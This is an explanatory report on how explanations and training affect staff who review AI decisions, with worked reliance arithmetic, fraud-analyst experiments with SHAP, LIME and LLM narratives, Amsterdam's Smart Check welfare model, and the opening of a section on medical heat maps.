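# Explaining AI-assisted decisions to the staff who review them: forms of explanation and the training reviewers need

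## What people who review AI decisions need to know

Insurers, hospitals, banks and public bodies use AI systems to score or flag cases and to recommend or take actions, and they usually ask a member of staff to check the result. This is called human review, human oversight or having a "human in the loop". Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define the human in the loop as a decision-maker who keeps the power to override the AI's recommendation. To use that power well, the person has to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Employers can help by providing training and explanations, which give reasons for an output. Onboarding is training on a particular system's strengths and errors, which staff receive before or when they first use it.

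Take a claims handler at a motor insurer who opens a file with a fraud flag on it and a score of 0.87. The policy was nineteen days old when the claim came in, this is the claimant's second claim of the year, and the garage on the repair invoice has turned up in earlier fraud cases. The handler can pay the claim or send it to the investigators, which will hold up the money for weeks. Before choosing, the handler would want to know:

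- Why did the system flag this file?
- How often is it wrong?
- What information did it not have?
- May I depart from it, and what happens if I do?

*Questioning the AI* (2020) reports that the practitioners interviewed raised the "why" question for every product they discussed, and often ranked it at the top. People tend to ask it when a decision surprises them, and they are usually making a comparison. For example, a claims handler may want to know why the system flagged this claim when it let a similar one through yesterday.

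Reviewers need to know how often the system is wrong about the cases they see, because its overall accuracy can badly mislead them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system flags 90 of those along with 198 honest ones. It has sorted about 98% of all claims correctly, but the handler sees only the 288 flagged claims, and fewer than a third of those are fraudulent.

The handler may have relevant information that the system lacks. For example, a phone note might record that the claimant changed insurers after moving house, which would explain the new policy, but the system reads only the structured fields.

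Reviewers also need to know whether they are allowed to disagree with the AI. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists the categories in a published bank of questions that users ask about AI: input, output, performance, how the system works overall, why, why not, what if, and what would change the result or leave it the same. Authority is not a category, presumably because it comes from the employer and not from the software. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include authority among the preconditions for intervening in their framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They also warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

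### Operators and the people around them

Other people also need the flag explained, for different purposes. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) separates seven roles around a machine-learning system. Creators build it and owners hold the intellectual property. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions informed by those outputs, and examiners audit or investigate. Decision-subjects are the people the decisions affect, and data-subjects are those whose personal data trained the system.

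In a claims office the operator and the executor are often the same person, so "operator" here means anyone inside the organisation who uses, reviews or supervises an AI system's output. A reviewer is an operator who checks individual decisions. The claimant is the decision recipient.

A developer looking for a fault wants thousands of cases and the system's internal numbers. For other people, it is useful to separate two kinds of explanation, as the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, does in *What goes into an explanation?* Process-based explanations cover how an organisation designed and governs its system, and outcome-based explanations cover what happened in a particular decision. An auditor will mostly want to see the process, while a claimant will mostly want the reasons for the outcome. The handler needs enough of both to decide one case in a few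 minutes, and may then have to pass the reasons on to the claimant.

Some operators supervise an AI system without approving its decisions. If the insurer lets an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over several steps on its own) pay small claims without asking, a member of staff may watch a dashboard and step in when something looks wrong. Unlike payments that need a reviewer's approval, these go out if the supervisor does nothing. Gaube and colleagues divide this job into monitoring and intervention. The supervisor has to receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority to act, and there must still be something they can do. People are also bad at watching passively for long periods.

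### Forms of explanation

A textual explanation gives reasons in words, from a short list of factors ("policy 19 days old; second claim this year") to a written paragraph. A visual explanation shows them in a picture, such as a bar chart of the factors or a heat map over a photograph of a damaged bumper. Many explanations of both kinds rest on feature attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each input contributed to the output.

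A tool-based explanation lets the operator query the system through an interface, for example by changing an input to see whether the flag disappears, or by calling up similar past claims. *Questioning the AI* gives an example of why a user would want this. LIME, a feature-attribution method, could show that a garment was predicted not to sell because it was boot cut. The user then wanted to know whether a skinny cut would do better, but couldn't learn this from a fixed list of factors.

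Each of these forms of explanation can be local or global. A local explanation covers one output, for example that this claim scored high mainly because of the garage. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, for example that it relies heavily on the age of the policy and performs poorly on commercial vans. Handlers need a local explanation to understand why a claim got its score, but they can learn how often the system is wrong from a global explanation during onboarding, before any file arrives.

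A faithful explanation matches what the system computed. Suppose the note on a claim gives the new policy as the reason for the flag, but the score came mostly from the claimant's postcode. The note is plausible, so the handler checks the policy date, finds an innocent reason for it and pays the claim, and nobody examines what produced the flag. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is simple enough to serve as the explanation. For example, it might add three points for a new policy and two for a second claim, and flag any claim that reaches five. A faithful explanation may still describe a bad calculation, and the explanation given for a correct flag may be false.

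A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. If the 0.87 on the file is a well-calibrated confidence score, about 87 of every 100 flags with that score will be correct. If the system is overconfident, far fewer will be. The number may also measure something other than confidence. In the ICO's fraud detection example, the output measures how far a person's transaction history is from other people's. A large distance means the person's history is unusual, but it is not a probability of fraud.

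### The arithmetic of review

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI's output. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, as when the handler refers an honest claimant to the investigators because the system raised a flag. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output, as when the handler pays a fraudulent claim despite a flag. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence, such as the phone note about the house move. The ICO pairs it with "automation-distrust bias", which is under-reliance caused by a lack of trust.

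For a yes/no decision, three numbers determine how good the final decisions are. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, a the rate at which the reviewer accepts right outputs, and c the rate at which the reviewer corrects wrong ones. Then:

final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·c

The formula works because rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves only the right one. When the answer is free text or one of many options, a reviewer can reject a wrong answer and still replace it with another wrong one.

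Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and a conscientious reviewer accepts 95% of its right outputs and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. The final decisions are then right 88.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30), which is worse than the AI alone. Out of 1,000 decisions, the reviewer removes 30 errors and adds 45. The table gives the same count for other reviewers.

| Per 1,000 decisions, p = 0.90 | a | c | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Final accuracy |
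|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Reviewer | 0.95 | 0.30 | 45 | 70 | 88.5% |
| Reviewer who catches more errors | 0.95 | 0.60 | 45 | 40 | 91.5% |
| Reviewer with an explanation that only raises acceptance | 0.98 | 0.12 | 18 | 88 | 89.4% |
| Reviewer whose training also bred suspicion | 0.91 | 0.60 | 81 | 40 | 87.9% |

A reviewer breaks even when they catch as many wrong AI outputs as they reject right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer accepts 95% of its right outputs, they must catch 45% of its errors to break even. To do better than break even, the share of errors caught, c, has to exceed (1 − a)·p/(1 − p), where a is the share of right outputs the reviewer accepts and p is the share of the AI's outputs that are right. This threshold rises steeply as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 5%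 of its right outputs cannot break even. A reviewer who caught every error would break even only by rejecting no more than about 1% of the right outputs.

In the row for the explanation that only raises acceptance, accuracy rises from 88.5% to 89.4%, which is an improvement by the usual measure. But the reviewer now corrects only 12% of the AI's errors, down from 30%. The figures would be the same if the reviewer had checked two out of every five files the way they did before and accepted the AI's decision on the other three without reading them.

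Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when reviewers cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, and so accept both at the same rate, expected accuracy rises steadily with the share accepted but never exceeds the accuracy of the AI alone. Anything that makes such reviewers accept more outputs will therefore look like an improvement, even if they end up accepting every output and the review has no effect.

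In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI whose accuracy was fixed at 75%. Participants who saw only the recommendation accepted 67.8% of right outputs and corrected 43.8% of wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 61.8%. A fuller display added separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, with a written reason for each. With it, acceptance of right outputs rose to 77.4% and correction of wrong ones fell to 35.4%, though that drop could be chance. Accuracy rose to 66.9%, still eight points below the AI alone. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8.

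### What an explanation or a course has to change

The measure to watch is the gap between how often a reviewer accepts right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. In the running example, the reviewer accepts 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 25 points, and the explanation that only raises acceptance shrinks it to 10. An explanation helps a reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones if it gives them some way to check the output against the case. For example, the handler can look up whether "the garage appears in four earlier fraud cases" but has no way to check "high-risk profile".

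Better discrimination is still not quite enough, as the last row of the table shows. In that row, a course doubles the share of errors that reviewers catch but also makes them more suspicious in general, so they accept 91% of right outputs instead of 95%, and accuracy falls to 87.9%. When the AI is right nine times in ten, one percentage point of a affects accuracy as much as nine points of c. A course therefore has to teach how rare the errors are as well as what they look like.

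The analysis so far treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true. If letting a wrong output through does k times as much harm as overturning a right one, the plain reviewer in the table does less harm than the AI alone when k is above 1.5, despite being less accurate. The suspicious reviewer does less harm than the plain one when k is above 1.2. Someone in the organisation has to choose k, and handlers need to know the value because it determines how much doubt justifies an override.

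The same formula applies to a supervisor who watches an agent, but doing nothing now counts as acceptance, so a starts close to 1 and the result depends almost entirely on c. To prevent an error, the supervisor has to notice it, interpret it correctly and stop it in time, and a clearer explanation improves only the interpretation. A supervisor who notices 80% of errors, correctly interprets 80% of those and stops 70% of the correctly interpreted ones in time will prevent about 45% of all errors.

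### Measuring reliance

Questionnaires about trust or satisfaction do not measure a or c. Trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, and reliance is behaviour in particular cases. A handler with forty files to clear by five o'clock may accept the outputs of a system they distrust. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier work in which people preferred and trusted the interface that gave them worse results, and a comparison in which perceived explainability was closely associated with trust but only modestly with accuracy. An explanation that only raises acceptance would probably score well on such a questionnaire, because the work goes faster and the reviewer agrees with the system more often.

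Researchers have moved towards behavioural measures but haven't agreed on which ones to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported the share of AI outputs that people accepted (the agreement fraction), and eight reported the share of decisions that people changed after seeing the AI's answer (the switch fraction). Reviewers can learn little from the agreement fraction alone, because the same fraction can lead to very different accuracy. In a worked example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI gets seven out of ten decisions right and a person accepts seven of its ten recommendations. The accuracy of the final decisions can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which seven the person accepts.

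Over-reliance and under-reliance rates measure responses to wrong and right outputs separately. In their simplest form, they are the share of wrong outputs a reviewer accepts (1 − c) and the share of right outputs a reviewer rejects (1 − a). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends this separate scoring after a test in which an explanation raised people's confidence but did not change their accuracy. Definitions vary, however. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean that a person accepts a larger share of outputs than the AI gets right, which describes totals rather than any single decision.

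A handler who accepts a correct flag may have weighed it, or may already have thought the claim was fraudulent. To separate the two, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants decide first, then see the AI's answer, then decide again. Two measures use the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the same cases to define over-reliance and under-reliance, based on whether the user switched.

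Most offices show reviewers the AI's flag first, so there is no initial judgement to record. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes using a control group that works without the AI instead. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI's answer on a case, but only 10% of those who see the answer do, then seeing it has reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. Averaging these rates separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong gives the two overall acceptance rates.

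Researchers who run experiments also know the correct answers, but they rarely test the staff who do the work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants. An employer can test its own staff but often doesn't know the correct answers. When the handler overrides a flag and pays the claim, nobody investigates, so the insurer may never learn whether the override was correct. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. Such a log is worth keeping, but it doesn't record the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted.

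The toolkit also suggests testing on a sample of decisions, and "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. Planting errors allows a more precise estimate of c, because a random sample may contain few errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 decisions will contain about 20 wrong outputs. A reviewer who corrects six of them has a measured c of 30%, but the true figure could be roughly 10% to 50%, a range that includes break-even. If the reviewer corrected 30 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 21% to 39%.

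## Fraud review: showing staff the factors behind a score

Fraud review is one of the few fields where researchers have tested explanations on professional reviewers with real cases. The explanations were lists of factors, sometimes rewritten as a paragraph, that analysts at banks and online shops see next to a score.

### From a score to a list of factors

A fraud model takes in dozens or hundreds of inputs, called features, and returns one score. To list the reasons for a score, software estimates how much each feature moved it, sorts the features by the size of that effect, keeps the top few and describes each in words. Estimating the effects is the hard part, because features act in combination and their combined effect can be divided among them in several defensible ways.

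The usual choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting a joint payoff among the players of a game. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the model learns that feature, over every possible order of revealing them. For feature i out of d features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

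The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's expected score given only the features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

A fraud model might score a motor claim on two features, whether the garage has appeared in earlier fraud cases (A) and whether the policy is new (B). The score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone, and 0.60 with both.

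| Order | Credit to A (garage) | Credit to B (new policy) |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the gap between the starting score and the final one. Shapley values always add up to this gap, which is a large part of their appeal.

The garage alone adds 0.20 to the score, and the new policy alone adds 0.10. When both are present, they add a further 0.20, which the method splits evenly between them, so the handler would see "garage +0.30, new policy +0.20". This list doesn't show that the two factors add more together than they do separately. A model in which the garage always added 0.30 and the new policy always added 0.20 would produce the same list.

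This can change a decision. Suppose the handler disregards the new policy because of the phone note about the house move. Going by the list, the score should drop from 0.60 to 0.40, but the model's score without the new policy is 0.30. If the insurer flags anything above 0.35, the handler would keep the flag even though the model's score would be below the threshold.

Most models need a value for every input, so to calculate a score "without the new policy", the software has to substitute something, such as zero, the average or values from other customers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in this choice. Some of them create impossible cases, such as a nineteen-day-old policy with ten years of claims, and base each factor's credit on the model's output for those cases.

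An exact calculation would need to consider every possible set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. SHAP, the best-known family of software for this job, uses shortcuts. TreeSHAP, its version for models built from decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

The Singapore bank OCBC uses TreeSHAP to explain why its model suspects certain customers of being money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has 280 features and passes on the ten with the largest contributions. Those contributions are in log-odds, not percentage points, so "+0.34" would raise a probability of 50% to about 58%, but a probability of 90% only to about 93%. Ten factors may also leave out much of what influenced the score, since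 the fifteen most influential features accounted for only about 46% of the total attribution across 400 customers.

LIME instead makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum become the list of factors. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same case can give different lists unless someone holds the settings fixed.

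*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared the six-factor lists that the two methods gave for the same payment transactions. On average, only 41% of the factors matched. LIME's lists included only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of them. Both lists are valid, because each method defines a contribution differently. But an analyst who sees only one list won't know that the other method would have named mostly different factors.

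### Turning the list into words

The safest translation uses fixed phrases. Someone writes a description of each feature once, and the software fills in the value. Jesus and colleagues did this, converting seconds into days and colouring each factor red if it raised the score and green if it lowered it. The screens in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* had phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high". This method can't introduce made-up facts, but the analyst has to work out why a high age should matter.

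*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to turn these factors into a short paragraph. GPT-4o receives a sentence about what the original model predicts, followed by each factor's name, value and contribution. For a house-price model, it turns "living area, 2,090 square feet, +16,382" into a sentence about the living space adding roughly $16,400. Users can supply a few hand-written examples to set the style. GPT-4o then uses a second prompt to grade each paragraph for accuracy, completeness and style, while a formula grades its length. If the grade is too low, the software can show the ordinary chart instead.

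Without examples, the paragraphs got full marks for accuracy and completeness but were far too long. Five hand-written examples mostly fixed the length and style but lowered the accuracy score from 4.0 to 3.1 out of 4. The best overall mix was one hand-written example and three that the software had generated and checked, which scored 3.8 for accuracy.

Comparative words seem to have caused some of the problems. When the examples described a file as "larger", the language model used such words too, but the list of contributions doesn't give a normal size, so the grader couldn't check them. This is probably why every paragraph in one of the nine test sets scored zero for accuracy. The grader also made errors. It had agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test paragraphs, but it later failed a correct paragraph about a poisonous mushroom.

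Reviewers need comparative words because "nine countries" means little unless they know how many is usual. OCBC's prompt therefore includes the median and 90th percentile for each factor. It also limits the language model to the ten factors and tells it not to speculate. Even so, when evaluators scored paragraphs from three language models on 20 alerts, the best model averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the worst averaged 2.55. The most common errors were exaggerating a factor's contribution, occasionally tenfold, and misreading the ratio between money coming in and money going out.

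One of the bank's published examples includes the statement that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes. The model's most influential feature overall is the customer's age in days, so the paragraph may well be describing a 32-year-old person as a long-standing account. The suggestion about intent is also unsupported, because a list of feature contributions contains no evidence of anyone's intentions. The analyst still confirmed the alert, so the flag was correct despite the apparent faults in the explanation.

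All 20 test alerts were for confirmed mules, so the test did not cover honest customers flagged by mistake, whom a misleading paragraph would harm most. The language model is prompted for red flags, and it can find some in an honest customer's file too. The prompt leaves no obvious place for factors that lowered the score.

OCBC's three analysts said the paragraphs took less effort than the SHAP charts they had seen before, and pointed them to warning signs they didn't usually monitor. They confirmed 89% of alerts, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. But that compares a new model with old rules, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding paragraphs. The analysts had also read the paragraphs when they confirmed the alerts, so paragraphs that were merely persuasive would raise the figure too.

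There is some controlled evidence that explaining a score in a paragraph helps people understand it. In a credit-scoring test, *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) found that readers of SHAP-based stories answered comprehension questions correctly more often than readers of the raw values. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which reviews that work, reports that the stories did not affect whether users agreed with the AI. Nobody seems to have tested what matters most to a fraud team, which is whether language-model summaries make reviewers more accurate or just more reliant. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) lists a controlled trial of this question among the studies still needed. Until there is one, it seems right to follow the advice in *Toward Auditable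 Fraud Detection* (2026) not to count a written rationale as evidence that the decision behind it is good.

### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Jesus and colleagues tested plain lists of factors with an online retailer whose model approves low-scoring transactions, declines high-scoring ones and sends the uncertain ones in between to people. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 of these uncertain transactions, half of them fraudulent. They judged 200 from the transaction data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 with each of three kinds of list, produced by SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

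With the data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time. Adding the score made them about 15 seconds faster per transaction, but their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as random guessing. With the lists, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but the differences from the score alone could be due to chance.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), who included several of the same researchers, thought the set-up was too far from the analysts' real job. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, they brought back the same three people and gave them transactions they hadn't seen, 500 in each of seven conditions. This time about 15% were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real queue. Analysts could also escalate a case to a senior colleague, which counted as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes. Two conditions used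 sham lists, one with features picked at random and one with irrelevant details such as the seconds in the timestamp.

The main measure, "percent dollar regret", was also new. It is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the transaction. A blocked honest sale cost 0.8 times its value, because the customer might pay another way and would probably come back. For transactions of the same size, a missed fraud cost 3.75 times as much as a blocked honest sale.

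| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP list | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter list | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME list | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
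| With random list | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant list | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the second experiment, the score did improve accuracy, and it saved 28 seconds per transaction. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of cases, at ten minutes per escalation. The score did not clearly reduce dollar regret.

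No list measurably improved accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts 14 to 16 seconds slower. The sham lists did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts felt surer with real lists. They said they were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with a list. They also recognised the sham lists as bad explanations, rating the information in them as much poorer.

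The difference in fraud rates is probably the biggest reason the two experiments had such different results. The analysts were used to a queue in which most transactions are honest, and in the first experiment they rejected only about a quarter of the data-only transactions, although half were fraudulent. A habit of approving leads to far more mistakes in a sample like that than in a realistic one.

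Accuracy is also a poor measure at the realistic fraud rate. An analyst who approved every transaction without looking would be right about 85% of the time, which is more accurate than any condition in the table. But if fraudulent and honest orders were of similar value, the same analyst would have a dollar regret of roughly 13%, which is worse than any condition.

The two experiments' results differ less than they first appear to. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was significant only for speed, and only compared with showing reviewers the data alone. The real difference is in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in one experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the other. Neither experiment found that adding a list of factors to the score reliably led to better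 decisions.

Both experiments have the same weaknesses. Only three analysts took part, although they were all the analysts the retailer had. Every analyst saw the conditions in the same general order, so the effect of the lists cannot be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. The experiments also covered only transactions the model was unsure about, and a list of reasons for an uncertain score may be of little use. Unlike at work, the analysts got no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when a list was worth reading.

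Later work has found much the same. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 reviews of fraud, credit, income and maternal health cases from 37 people. None of the eight versions of Shapley explanations improved accuracy over showing no explanation, but three of them raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50%. The versions that people found clearest were not the ones that did best on the usual technical tests of explanation quality. Only five of the 37 people were professional fraud analysts, so the results are mostly evidence about people who don't do that job.

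*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) observed analysts in a related field, who look for crimes committed by the same offender. They often checked the AI's suggestions against their usual manual comparison of behaviour. Reviewers ought to check a list of factors in the same way, and the time this takes may be why the lists slowed the fraud analysts down.

### Smart Check: an interpretable model in Amsterdam

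SHAP and LIME explain a complex model after the fact. Amsterdam tried an interpretable model instead when it built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns one curve for each input. For example, the curve for registered addresses shows how much each number of addresses adds to or subtracts from an applicant's total. During training, the software cycles through the inputs many times, adjusting one curve slightly at each step to reduce the remaining error. To score an applicant, the model reads one value off each curve, adds these values to a constant and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

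In an invented example, the model starts with a constant of −1.0 and adds 0.5 for an applicant's earlier benefits, 0.4 for assets and 0.6 for three addresses. The total is 0.5, which converts to a score of 0.62. Smart Check's threshold was 0.56, so this application would be flagged. If two of the addresses turn out to be a clerical error and the 0.6 is removed, the score falls to 0.48 and the application is no longer flagged. The caseworker can calculate the model's exact score this way, which the handler with the Shapley list could not do. Some models of this type also have terms for pairs of inputs, so they would list the joint effect of the garage and the new policy separately.

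Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, the algorithm showed which data had led to a flag. The entry doesn't describe what caseworkers saw on their screens, but it does set out the human checks. One employee decided whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff received training in using the model's output and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

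The city tested an early version on past applications and found that it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The developers changed the weights of cases in the training data until the gap had nearly closed, then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023.

The pilot tested whether the model's wrongful flags fell evenly on different groups and whether it chose cases better than caseworkers did. The city measured the first as the share of each whole group that the model flagged by mistake. The model failed both tests. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model and its results, found that the bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others and women 22% more often than men. The model also sent more people to be investigated, and the chance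 that an investigation was warranted hardly changed.

Accounts differ on how directly the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced manual screening, leaving nothing to compare it with during the pilot.

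The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but admitted that the city couldn't be certain the system did not discriminate. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own tests had also found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

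An interpretable model could not have prevented this by itself. A caseworker who opened a file and saw "assets, three addresses, earlier benefits" would have had a faithful explanation and could have checked every item. But the bias was a pattern across hundreds of files, and each file looked reasonable on its own. A single file also could not have shown that the model flagged too many people. More than half the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low for the real population. Staff would have needed counts of how often the flags were wrong, and for whom, to notice either problem.

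### Checking files without reasons: the childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was trying to avoid repeating a national scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

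Staff reportedly checked the flagged files without being told why the system had picked them. With no stated reason to test, a reviewer can only search the whole file for something wrong. Because they know a computer has marked the file as suspicious, a missing signature or an unclear receipt may look like confirmation. If the screen had shown the reason, staff could at least have asked whether it was a fair reason to suspect anyone. The Smart Check caseworkers were much better able to question an individual flag, even though their system failed too.

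### Interpretable models or explanations afterwards?

In the best-known case for interpretable models, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of complex models mislead people because they don't faithfully reflect the calculation. She also called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, accepts the first claim but finds the second slightly too strong. He used Swiss records, with well over 160,000 jobseekers in most years, to predict who would become long-term unemployed. Explainable boosting machines, which are interpretable, did nearly as well as the best complex models.

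A small gap can matter when a bank scores 30,000 customers a week. Size is also a problem, because people can study fifteen curves, but a model with OCBC's 280 features would need 280. Analysts would again be reading a top-ten list, though an exact one. Sometimes there is no choice because the model is already running. Jesus and colleagues explained the retailer's model afterwards because they weren't allowed to change it.

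The fraud experiments also don't show that interpretable models would help reviewers decide better, because neither experiment tested one. Faithful reasons might be as little use as SHAP lists. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studied a complex model that another major Dutch city had used to detect welfare fraud, and concluded that several of its major hazards would have remained if the city had used an interpretable model.

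Still, where there are only a few dozen inputs, the interpretable model seems the better default. Reviewers don't have to wonder whether another explanation method would have given different reasons, and outsiders can inspect the whole calculation. Anyone who wants the complex model should have to show, on the organisation's own cases, that it catches enough extra fraud to justify losing these advantages.

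Teams that have to keep a complex model can still improve the list. In interviews after the second experiment, the three analysts asked for reasons they could easily check against the rest of the transaction on a single screen. They also wanted a record of how accurate such explanations had been. One analyst had been double-checking every explanation, while another had stopped using ones that didn't make sense and got through the transactions much faster.

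## Medical imaging: heat maps shown to clinicians

In experiments, clinicians have mostly failed to notice when a heat map highlighted the wrong part of an image. If an AI reports pneumonia and the colour falls on the patient's shoulder, for example, the doctor ought to notice the error. A heat map seems to offer the easily checked reasons that the fraud analysts wanted, because it marks the AI's reason directly on the X-ray.

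### How software makes a heat map

A heat map, or saliency map, is feature attribution applied to the parts of an image. The best-known method is gradient-weighted class activation mapping, usually called Grad-CAM after the short title of the 2016 paper that introduced it.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which detect many small patterns in an image. The last pattern-finding layer produces a stack of coarse grids, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained such a network on chest X-rays. Their network reduces a 320-by-320-pixel image to 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells.

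To explain a pneumonia score, the software first works out how much the score would change if a channel's values rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and its average over the grid becomes the channel's weight. The software then adds up the weighted channels at every cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat at cell u = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(u))

Aₖ(u) is the strength of pattern k at cell u, and wₖ is the weight of that channel. Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, often from blue for the lowest values to red for the highest.

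Suppose there are only two channels, one for cloudy patches, with a weight of +0.5, and one for clear lung, with a weight of −0.2. A cell with 4 units of cloudiness and no clear lung gets 2.0 and turns red. A cell with 3 units of clear lung and no cloudiness gets −0.6, which becomes zero and turns blue. The clear lung counted against pneumonia, but its cell looks the same on the map as one where the model found nothing.

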